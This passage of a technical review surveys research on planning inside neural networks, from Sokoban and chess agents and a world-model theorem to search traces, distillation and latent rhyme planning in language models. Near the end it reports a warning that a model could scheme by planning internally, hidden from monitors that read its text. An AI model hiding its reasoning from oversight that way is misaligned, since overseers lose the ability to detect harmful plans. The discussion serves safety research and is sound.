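2. Learned weights copy this activity from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
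4. If a box has two possible directions, the more active one suppresses the other.

To check this description, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. Directly changing the box channels altered the action as intended in 86.3% of cases. The gain over the earlier probe was much larger for the player's direction, where the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. They attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight probes put on channels that are only correlated with the plan, like h₂ in the example above.

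The weights that extend a route encode where a box ends up after each push, so they amount to part of a model of the game, although nobody built one in. The activity in the path channels also resembles action-values, but it leaves out part of the reward, because nothing in the channels adds up the game's 0.1 penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box and the target sooner. The researchers used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Choosing the route that connects first does no harm in ordinary levels, but an engineer who assumed that the network compares rewards would wrongly predict what it does in levels where the longer route connects first.

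### What extra computation does

DRC networks solve more levels if they have to wait at the start, and these studies show how the extra ticks help. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps (15 ticks), the routes the probes read out matched its later moves increasingly well. During training, this kind of benefit became reliable only once the plans were well formed.

In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. In the levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Waiting apparently lets the network complete its plan before it makes a move it can't undo. It also removed about 75% of the circles that the agent walks early in a level, which supports the view that the agent circles to gain time.

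The researchers replaced the network's output layers with probes so that it could run on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it had trained on. It then solved long zigzag levels up to 15 × 15, but none of 16 × 16 or more, no matter how much extra time it had. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend a route 1.4 times as large, which kept longer routes stable, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level.

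### How far the findings agree

All these studies find that a network stores future moves and that changing them changes its action. They disagree about whether this is *search*, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that they found no sign of search. Bush and colleagues describe the same design as searching in both directions at once. The 2025 study partly settles the question by showing that two routes for one box can be active at the same time and that the network follows the stronger one. But a route's strength depends on when it connects and on built-in biases, not on a full estimate of its reward.

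The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not fully independent. The three chess studies belong to one line of work on Leela's network. The three Sokoban studies share an author, and most of their results concern one network design. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different kind of network, but when Taufeeque and colleagues tested a different kind, they could confirm only some of their own findings. Jenner and colleagues mention that the ChessBench networks might also look ahead, because their design and strength are similar to those of Leela's network.

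The evidence for unfamiliar states is mixed. The Sokoban network's method carries over to many larger boards it never trained on. The chess network's look-ahead also carries over to rare sacrifices, but a tendency learned from ordinary positions often overrides the result.

### A theorem about models contained in policies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question without examining activations. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent's actions must contain a model of its environment. Their target is an idea that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that intelligent behavior needs no internal model because the world can serve as its own model. The theorem has four premises:

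1. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The agent sees the complete state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
3. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this state" or "take this action there", or a choice between several such sequences.
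4. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then anyone who can observe what the agent does for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time a robot pushes it, then closes again. The robot must push it ten times and can choose between two goals, "the door opens at most r times" and "it opens more than r times". The two goals begin with different actions, so the robot's first action reveals its choice. For r = 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success. For r = 7, the first has a 62% chance. A perfect agent switches to the first goal at r = 7, and an observer who sees this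 can conclude that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74, a range that narrows with more pushes.

An imperfect agent makes the switching point less certain. If δ is 0.4, the robot may choose "more than 7" even though its chance is 38% and the other option's is 62%, because 38 is more than 60% of 62, so the switch may come at 8.

For an agent with δ = 0.5 and goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the bound on the error is 14 percentage points for an outcome with a probability of 50%. For a 1% risk of slipping, the bound is 2.8 points, so the recovered model may leave out the risk. This second bound falls below one point only when goals can have more than about 400 sub-goals. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the maximum number of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that agents don't have to learn very rare transitions, but in safety work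 those transitions are often the important ones.

The theorem also requires goals with several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state has to know which action is most likely to reach the state it wants, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that the actions of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the fourth premise, but had low regret on average. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the bound.

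### What the theorem leaves out

Most surrogates in engineering don't meet the theorem's premises. A network that copies a chess engine or a reactor's controller has only one goal, so nobody can test it with the bets. The first premise also excludes environments with irreversible steps. A robot that falls over the edge can't return, a Sokoban player can't pull a box out of a corner, and a captured chess piece stays off the board. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the findings from the Sokoban and chess networks, and those findings don't confirm it.

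Richens and colleagues note that their proof covers only agents that see the complete state. It shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. They add that the recovered model can miss things the agent has learned but fails to act on because it plans badly. A probe might find these things, as with the correct moves in forgotten chess puzzles.

Richens and colleagues also object to probing. Researchers train a probe on answers they supply, so the model they find may be partly in the probe rather than in the agent. When researchers test for the model by changing the agent's internal state, they expect the agent to adapt sensibly to the change. Richens and colleagues argue that this comes close to assuming that the agent already has a model.

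They conclude from the theorem that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a model. This follows if "general" means meeting the fourth premise for long goals. Brooks's view could still hold for agents with a few fixed tasks. They also suggest using recovered models to check an agent's plans for safety, and call for methods that scale better. Even their test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

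### Turning an explanation into a proof

Explaining how a network works can sometimes lead to a proof that covers all inputs, not just the tested ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

Suppose a network for this task receives four whole numbers from 1 to 64. Running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long, and each additional number makes it 64 times longer.

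Suppose someone has worked out the mechanism. The network gives every number n a weight of e^s(n), adds up the weights of equal numbers, and outputs the number with the largest total. If s rises by more than ln 3 (about 1.1) from each number to the next, three smaller numbers can never outweigh the largest one, so the network is always right. Checking that s meets this condition takes only 63 comparisons.

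Suppose that s always rises by at least 2, except between 40 and 41, where it rises by 0.5. The 63 comparisons then prove that the network is right on all inputs except those in which 41 is the largest number and 40 also appears. There are 19,202 such inputs, so the accuracy is at least 99.89%. The network actually fails on only 472 of these, those with a single 41 and at least two 40s, so its accuracy is 99.997%. The short proof gives a looser bound because it does not account for how often each number appears. A slightly longer proof that counts repeats would give the exact figure.

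*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. A wrong explanation doesn't produce a false guarantee, because the program still has to allow for the worst case, but it makes the bound too low to be useful. The bound therefore also measures how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that understanding their networks better led to shorter proofs, though they call this evidence preliminary.

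The networks Gross and colleagues studied had one layer and only attention heads. The main obstacle was that small, unstructured errors accumulated. An explanation describes a network's weights only approximately, and what remains looks like noise. A proof has to allow for all of this noise pushing towards the wrong answer at once, and these allowances build up, much like the computed ranges in the walkway example. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases. This would make larger networks easier to handle but would no longer provide a guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later applications of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

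The Sokoban network, with 1.29 million parameters, would be a much harder case. The researchers who studied it believe nobody has described a network this complex in more detail, but they found no clear role for 21 of its 96 channels. A proof that the agent never makes a level unsolvable would have to account for the worst effects those channels could have.

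## Planning inside language-model agents

A language model is a network that repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) and adds it to the text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network's probabilities for the possible tokens. A language-model agent acts through the text it writes, such as commands for a web browser or a robot. It often writes a plan before acting, and may write out intermediate reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before the plan.

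When a language model writes a plan, it usually isn't approximating any particular planner, because its training text contains the results of many people's planning, not the output of a single procedure. Developers have also trained models on more definite targets: the steps of a search algorithm, the answers that a model reaches after written reasoning, and the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out to be right.

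### Learning the steps of a search

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write out the steps of A\*, a search algorithm. On a grid, A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of moves from the start, g, to an estimate of the moves still needed, h, and it explores the cell with the lowest total first. If h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, A\* always finds a shortest path.

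In the grid with the crate, number the columns 0 to 2 from the left and the rows 0 to 2 from the bottom. After the starting cell, the record of the search, or *trace*, could begin like this:

| Trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c1 c3 | List the top left cell, one move from the start and at least three from the goal |
| create 0 0 c1 c3 | List the bottom left cell, with the same numbers |
| close 0 2 c1 c3 | Explore the top left cell |
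| create 1 2 c2 c2 | List the top middle cell, two moves from the start and at least two from the goal |

The trace ends when the search reaches the goal, and the plan comes after it. Some of the models learned to write the trace and then the plan, while others learned to write only the plan. Lehnert and colleagues tested both kinds on 200 new Sokoban puzzles.

| What the model writes | Parameters | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
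|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Trace and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Shortened trace and plan (Searchformer) | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

To shorten the traces, the researchers had the small model write 32 traces for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan and trained the model on it if it was shorter than the original. After three rounds, the traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A\*'s. With shortened traces, the small model did about as well as a plan-only model 17 times its size.

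Taking fewer search steps doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the model runs its whole network for every token, while an ordinary program needs only a few operations per step. The model still searches in text at every decision, so it doesn't amortise the search in the usual sense. It also loses A\*'s guarantee of a shortest path.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, instead trained a model on imperfect searches. In their task, Countdown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They generated traces with 12 search strategies, and only about 57% of the traces reached the target. The model solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for a model trained only on correct solutions. It did slightly worse than the search programs did on average, but those programs had an exact calculator, while the model had to do the arithmetic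 itself and made about two errors per search.

The length of the traces limits both methods. With five numbers instead of four, a Countdown search can take 60,000 tokens, almost 15 times what the model could process. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that the Countdown traces were short enough only because heuristics guided the searches, and that this reduced performance somewhat. Lehnert and colleagues warn that a trace may grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

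### Correct plans from incorrect steps

These results seemed to show that the models had learned to search. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by checking the traces as well as the plans. They trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. A program then replayed each trace and rejected it if, for example, it entered a wall, explored a cell that wasn't on the list, or led to a different path from the one in the plan.

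They also trained models on swapped traces, where each maze came with its own correct plan but the trace of a different maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Valid plans, no traces | Valid plans, correct traces | Valid plans, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | | 56.2% | 89.1% |
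| Random walls | Caves | | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did better than the models trained on correct ones. Writing a trace helped a great deal, whether or not it was correct for the maze. Accuracy fell as more of the training traces were swapped, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces need to be consistent rather than correct.

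Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a valid plan through an invalid trace. This happened for 2% of the valid plans in the first row and 19% in the third. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the plan, the random-wall model's rate of valid plans rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on mazes without loops didn't show this decline.

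One illegal step invalidates a trace that may be thousands of tokens long, so a trace that failed the test may have been nearly right. However, this can't explain the success of the swapped traces. The experiments used small models and mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model. *Position* (2025) draws on the same experiments to argue that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a readable trace followed by a correct plan doesn't show how the network found the plan.

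High accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned the algorithm either. In a separate test, a model trained on mazes of limited difficulty solved 67.8% of new mazes in the same range but only 16.2% of the hardest mazes, which needed longer searches. A program that runs A\* still finds a shortest path in a harder maze, but takes longer.

### Moving written reasoning into the weights

A developer can also train a model to skip the reasoning. Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2, so this method is known as *System 2 distillation*:

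1. The model answers each question several times, with written reasoning.
2. The developer keeps the majority answer and drops the question if there is no majority.
3. The developer deletes the reasoning and trains the same model to give the answer directly.

The reference planner here is the model itself when it writes extra text before answering. In 2024, researchers tried distillation on Llama-2-70B-chat, a language model from Meta. One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After distillation, it got 98.0% right without rephrasing.

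The copy did so much better than its reference partly because majority voting removed many wrong answers from the training data. Without that filter, it reached 87.5%. Training also gave the model practice at the task. On a coin-flip puzzle, distillation preserved most of the benefit of rephrasing but did not increase it (75.7%, compared with 77.2% for rephrasing and 56.1% for direct answers).

The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. One likely reason is that each calculation needs the result of the one before, and a model answering directly has very few passes through its layers to do them all. A later method avoids this problem by replacing the written steps with lists of numbers inside the network and training the model to take shortcuts through them. On GSM8K, it was about as accurate as training a model to write out its reasoning, but used 92% fewer tokens and ran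 more than 20 times as fast. The model still computes intermediate steps, but people can't read them.

### Judges that predict the outcome

Whether an answer is right often becomes clear only at the end. A *process reward model* is a network that scores an unfinished answer, so that the agent can drop a bad attempt early. If developers train it to predict success, it estimates

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = P(the final answer is right | question x, tokens y₁ … yₜ)

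This is a state value, so it depends on the policy that completes the answer. A strong model may reach a correct result from an unfinished answer when a weak one can't. Some developers instead train the judge on human labels of whether each step is correct, but a correct step doesn't always help solve the problem. Gandhi and colleagues note that these labels are also expensive to collect for complex tasks.

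In *LLM2* (2024), a language model proposes several candidates for each next token, and a judge's scores help determine which one the model writes. The paper reports substantial gains for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It calls the judge a "verifier", but the judge is a trained network that can approve a wrong step, so it isn't sound in the sense used for proofs.

A judge's errors matter most when few attempts are correct. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it approves 9 correct and 9 wrong, so only half of the approved attempts are correct. Picking the attempt with the highest score also favors attempts the judge overrates, as with any learned evaluator.

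### Correcting the student on its own answers

*On-policy distillation* applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. A small model, the student, writes an answer, and a larger model, the teacher, computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p_student‖p_teacher), in which the student's distribution comes first instead of second. This divergence becomes very large if the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

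*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic checker that scores each complete answer the student gives to a math problem during training. "Verifiable" refers only to these final answers. Whoever trains the student runs the checker, which doesn't assess the steps of the reasoning or how closely the student matches the teacher. The method doesn't certify the finished student.

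For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The student writes four answers, and the checker scores them.
2. For each answer Y, the program calculates D = log(p_teacher(Y) / p_start(Y)), where p_start is the student before training. D is high if the teacher is much more likely than the untrained student to write that answer.
3. The program calculates the correlation c between D and the checker's scores.
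4. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards a target proportional to p_teacher^(1 + λc) · p_start^(−λc), with λ = 0.25.

If the teacher tends to prefer the right answers, c is positive and the target goes further than the teacher, but if it tends to prefer the wrong ones, the target moves back towards the untrained student. For example, if the first two answers are right, the last two are wrong, and D is 3, 1, 2 and −2, then c is 0.53. With this c, if only two tokens are possible and the untrained student gives one a probability of 20% while the teacher gives it 40%, the target gives it about 43%.

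| Training method | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 64.7% | 50.9% |
| Going past the teacher by a fixed amount | 65.3% | 52.3% |
| Using the checker to set the amount | 66.4% | 53.3% |

The figures are average accuracy on eight math benchmarks, where the teacher scored 64.2%. Using the checker improved on the fixed version by only about one percentage point. With four answers per problem, about 65% of the groups had all correct or all incorrect answers. This leaves c undefined, so the program used the fixed amount for those groups.

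The method adds little computation. It has to keep a copy of the untrained student in memory and run it once over each batch of answers. But it also needs training problems that a program can grade and access to the teacher's token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Each training run used eight A100 GPUs.

The experiment also tests the teacher as a judge by comparing its preferences with the checker's scores. The correlation was positive on average throughout training, but near zero or negative for a substantial minority of problems. Even a stronger model's preferences therefore do not reliably indicate whether an answer is right.

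In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given additional information. *PAST* (2026) gives the example of a reference solution that the student can't see. Its checker likewise returns only 0 or 1 for the whole answer. The risk described for planners that have more information than their copies also applies to self-distillation, because a teacher that already has the solution may not show the student how to find it.

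### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

A language model may also plan without writing the plan down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

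*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model's activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the second line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it".

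*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must have a representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (*backward planning*). Predicting the future word with a probe isn't enough, because a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but doesn't plan.

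They tested this on Qwen-3, a family of open models, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the features for "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, making these features five times as strong made "an" much more likely.

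This planning extends only a word or two ahead. The larger models rhymed more than half of the couplets and often represented the rhyme word in advance, but seldom selected the earlier words to fit it.

Other tests on couplets have given conflicting results on how common such planning is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line in all three model families they studied. But replacing those activations had a substantial effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept relying on the first line's rhyme word while writing the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of both forward and backward planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

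The two results may be compatible. A model that keeps attending to the first line could still choose words that lead to a rhyme without storing its choice at the end of that line. The studies aren't fully independent, because Ameisen also worked on the original Claude study. None of them shows a model comparing several courses of action by their consequences, which an agent with a long task needs to do.

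### Why a proof is out of reach

Bounding how far a network can differ from the planner it approximates requires an exact planner, a bounded set of states, a network that a solver can analyze, and a tolerance for errors. The maze models meet the first requirement because A\* is an exact program, but most language-model agents have no exact planner to compare against. In System 2 distillation, the reference is a majority vote over random samples of the model's own answers. On GSM8K these votes were right only 57% of the time, so a model that copied them perfectly would still be wrong 43% of the time.

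The mazes have finitely many states, but far too many to check, since a 30 × 30 grid allows about 10²⁷¹ arrangements of walls. An agent that reads web pages and email has an open-ended set of inputs, many of them written by other people, so nobody can specify in advance which texts the proof should cover.

The networks are also too large for exact verification. The exact proofs about controllers and collision avoidance covered networks with at most a few hundred ReLU units, while even the maze models have hundreds of millions of parameters. They also have attention layers, which the solvers used in those proofs can't describe exactly. A small error in the probabilities can change which token the model writes, and one wrong token can send the robot into a wall or delete the wrong file. A plan made of separate commands usually lacks the margin that a controller can keep for such errors.

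### Checking each plan instead

An engineer can check every plan the network writes without analyzing the network itself. A *plan validator* uses a description of the task that lists each action's conditions and effects. It starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking that the action's conditions hold and then applying its effects. After the last action, it checks that the goal holds. VAL is a standard validator for plans in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. If nobody has written down the conditions and effects, the engineer can check the plan in a simulator instead.

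Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. A validator needs 20 steps to check a 20-move plan in the grid, while an exhaustive search has about 1.1 trillion sequences to try. *LLM-Modulo*, a framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this difference. The language model proposes a plan, external checkers look for faults, and the model uses their criticism to try again until a plan passes. The agent's safety then depends on the checkers, not on the model's reasoning.

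The maze experiments show how much such a loop can achieve. In mazes without loops, the model trained on correct traces wrote a valid plan 79.9% of the time. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one valid plan in three attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.799)³ = 99.2%

The real figure is probably lower, since the model is likely to fail again on a maze it has already failed. The same model solved none of 1,000 cave mazes. A validator would have rejected every bad plan, but the agent would probably never have had a good one.

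A math checker of the kind used in on-policy distillation often can't be used this way after training, because it normally needs a known answer to compare against, while a maze validator can check a path using only the maze.

A valid plan can still fail if the task description is wrong, and so can a planner's own plan. If the map of the grid is outdated, the validator approves a route that the crate now blocks. If the description omits both slipping and the rule about staying out of the bottom row, the validator also approves the bottom route. A language model that writes both the task description and the plan may make the same mistake in each, and the validator then approves the flawed plan.

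Validity also says nothing about quality. Valmeekam and colleagues counted any legal path to the goal, however long.

### What disappears with the written steps

When a model is trained to reason within its weights and write only the final plan, a validator can still check the plan, but nobody can check the steps that led to it. In the maze experiments, the traces showed that some correct plans came with invalid searches, which would have been hidden if the model had written only the plan.

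The model also loses a way to use more computation on harder problems. How much this matters depends on whether it was using the extra text for that. Outside the training distribution, the length of the maze models' traces had little to do with how hard a maze was. One model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no maze in them, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model could scheme by planning without writing the plan out, which would not alert people or programs that monitor its text. Valmeekam and colleagues answer such concerns by arguing that the text was never a reliable record of the model's reasoning, and they recommend independent checks of the model's decisions in safety-critical uses. Their experiments give good reason not to treat a chain of thought as proof of how a model reached its decision. But text that openly describes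 a harmful plan is still a useful warning. Examining activations is a poor replacement so far, because the clearest findings concern a rhyme or the choice between "a" and "an".

Developers can avoid some of this loss by turning the model's ability into ordinary software. *Program Distillation* (2026) describes programs that a language model produces and that then run without it. As with a distilled network, the model does the reasoning only once, in advance. Engineers can also read and test the program's code line by line, which they cannot do with the network's weights.
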